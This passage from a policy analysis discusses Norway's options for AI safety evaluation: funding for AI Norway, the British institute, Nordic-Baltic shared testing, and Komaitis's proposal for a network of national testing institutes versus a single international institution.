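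The statement could still be more useful to Norway than another declaration. Finland is represented in the evaluation network through the EU, but Norway is not a member, so the British institute could be its quickest source of tested methods. Suppose British testers find that a new model is good at attacking the control systems of hydroelectric dams, which supply most of Norway's electricity. An exchange of "knowledge of the capabilities and risks" ought to cover that finding. But the statement does not settle whether the British may pass on what a developer has told them in confidence, and it gives Norwegian testers no access to any model. Britain could hardly promise such access, because its own depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as events in September showed, of the US government.

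### What Norway can test itself

In their article of 24 August, four weeks before the launch, Johansson and Wold wrote that Norway lagged behind the international discussion of AI safety and that the world's countries would eventually have to coordinate on it. Both are on the board of Tryggere KI ("Safer AI"), a campaign group. Støre's call gave them much of what they wanted in diplomacy, but Norway's ability to test models has been slower to catch up.

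Norway's government has proposed 45.1 million kroner (about US$4.5 million) for AI Norway in 2027, including an extra 30 million for AI safety. AI Norway would use the extra money to evaluate models, advise on risks and recommend which models suit which purposes. The 30 million is less than half of what Canada promised its institute per year on average. Norway has about a seventh of Canada's population, but testing a model costs the same in a small country as in a large one.

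The sum could pay for a serious team. If an experienced tester costs 1.5 million kroner a year with overheads, a dozen would cost 18 million, leaving 12 million for computing and everything else. Singapore's team for the network's joint tests was apparently about that size, but it already had its own software. AI Norway also has to advise the whole public sector.

Lasse Ruud, who runs the Norwegian company PowerAI, doubts that the government has thought this through. Ruud (2026) writes in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?* that AI Norway is supposed to do some testing itself and take other methods, tools and assessments from international experts. He thinks this division of work could be sensible, but he asks which part Norwegians need to do, and who at AI Norway will know enough to choose the tests and decide which mistakes matter most.

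Ruud gives the example of a local council that wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions. One model writes clear, friendly answers but sometimes overlooks an exception in the council's rules. Another is more cautious and passes more questions to staff. The manager of the phone queue would prefer the first, and the official who has to fix the results of a wrong answer would prefer the second. A single national recommendation would hide that choice, so Ruud wants councils to see how the testers reached their verdict.

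Ruud also suggests a job that a small team could do well. If twenty councils are considering similar products, one thorough study of a model's weakness could save the other nineteen work and a bad purchase. He would judge the result by whether the advice arrived in time and whether any council changed its demands on the supplier. He then asks whether the minister would count it as a success if ten councils decided not to buy. That is a good question because AI Norway also has to get more organisations to use AI. Ruud sells AI himself and may not welcome a state body that grades products, but he points to a real conflict between promoting AI and assessing it, and Taiwan's digital ministry faces much the same one.

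Norway began other preparations after the call. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reported that in October the government was working on a new AI safety strategy while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. In November the digital ministry set up an expert group to quickly assess what AI means for the country's basic security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). Norway therefore asked other countries for controls before it had finished assessing its own exposure. Acting in that order is defensible when models change every few months, but it left Norwegian diplomats with little evidence of their own to bring to Paris.

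Norway will chair Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, and Micaelsen has made the safety of frontier AI the main priority. Nordic Defence Sector reports that Norway will use the year to follow up the September call. The most practical follow-up would probably be shared testing. The eight countries could agree on one set of questions, translate it into their languages and run it on every important model release. Testers in each country would mark the answers in their own language. Estonia could contribute its experience of cyber exercises. Shared testing would not give the countries access to models before release, but it would provide some of the "trusted evaluation" in the call's second demand without waiting for the UN.

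### One institution or many evaluators

Komaitis supports the call's demands for testing, common standards and wider access to expertise, but he has doubts about the proposed institution. He worries that governments will depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. His remedy is to build expertise in many countries and connect it.

His model is the internet, which no single body runs. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, five regional registries hand out the numbers that identify devices, and ICANN coordinates domain names. Internet security developed similarly. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, the United States set up a response centre. Countries, companies and universities formed their own response teams, and the American centre never became a world authority. In 1990 some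 of these teams created a forum, FIRST, to share what they knew.

For AI, Komaitis wants national and regional institutes whose results others can compare and repeat. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a risk in a local language or a public service that a tester in Silicon Valley would miss. The institutes would need common standards, a safe way to share sensitive findings, accreditation to show they can be trusted with frontier systems, and "pathways to controlled model access".

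The plan is attractive for small states because they could begin at once, nobody could veto it, and it suits their strengths. But access to models is the hardest item on Komaitis's list, and the internet is a poor guide to it. A bank's response team in 1990 could examine the bank's own computers, whereas a tester in Nairobi or Oslo needs a model that belongs to a company in San Francisco. A network of thirty institutes has no more right to that model than a single institute does. When the US government cut off foreign access in June, a larger network would have lost the same models at the same time. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, but that concentration is what makes access so difficult.

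Linked institutes also have no authority to bring governments together. If testers in four countries found that a new model could disable power grids, they could warn each other and their ministers within hours. Somebody would still have to call a meeting, and governments that had not agreed on what counts as an emergency could spend the first days arguing about whether this was one. An institution with thresholds agreed in advance would prevent that argument, or at least move it to a time when less was at stake.

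The advantage of a new institution is easy to exaggerate. Governments can already meet when enough of them want to, as the Security Council did on AI in September. A new institution also could not compel access unless the countries where the developers are based gave it that power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and had both superpowers as members. But neither the United States nor China signed the September call, and an institution founded without them could inspect models only from countries that build very few.

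Komaitis's plan and the institution are less opposed than his title suggests. The September signatories asked for both, and an institution would need competent testers to determine when a model had crossed a threshold. With limited money and no American support, it makes sense to assemble the testers first. In the meantime, the right to demand access to a model will most likely have to come from the EU's AI Act. Norway is outside the EU, but six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries are members. Finland could ask the Commission to appoint experts from a joint Nordic and Baltic team, who could then examine a model that its developer had refused to show Norway.
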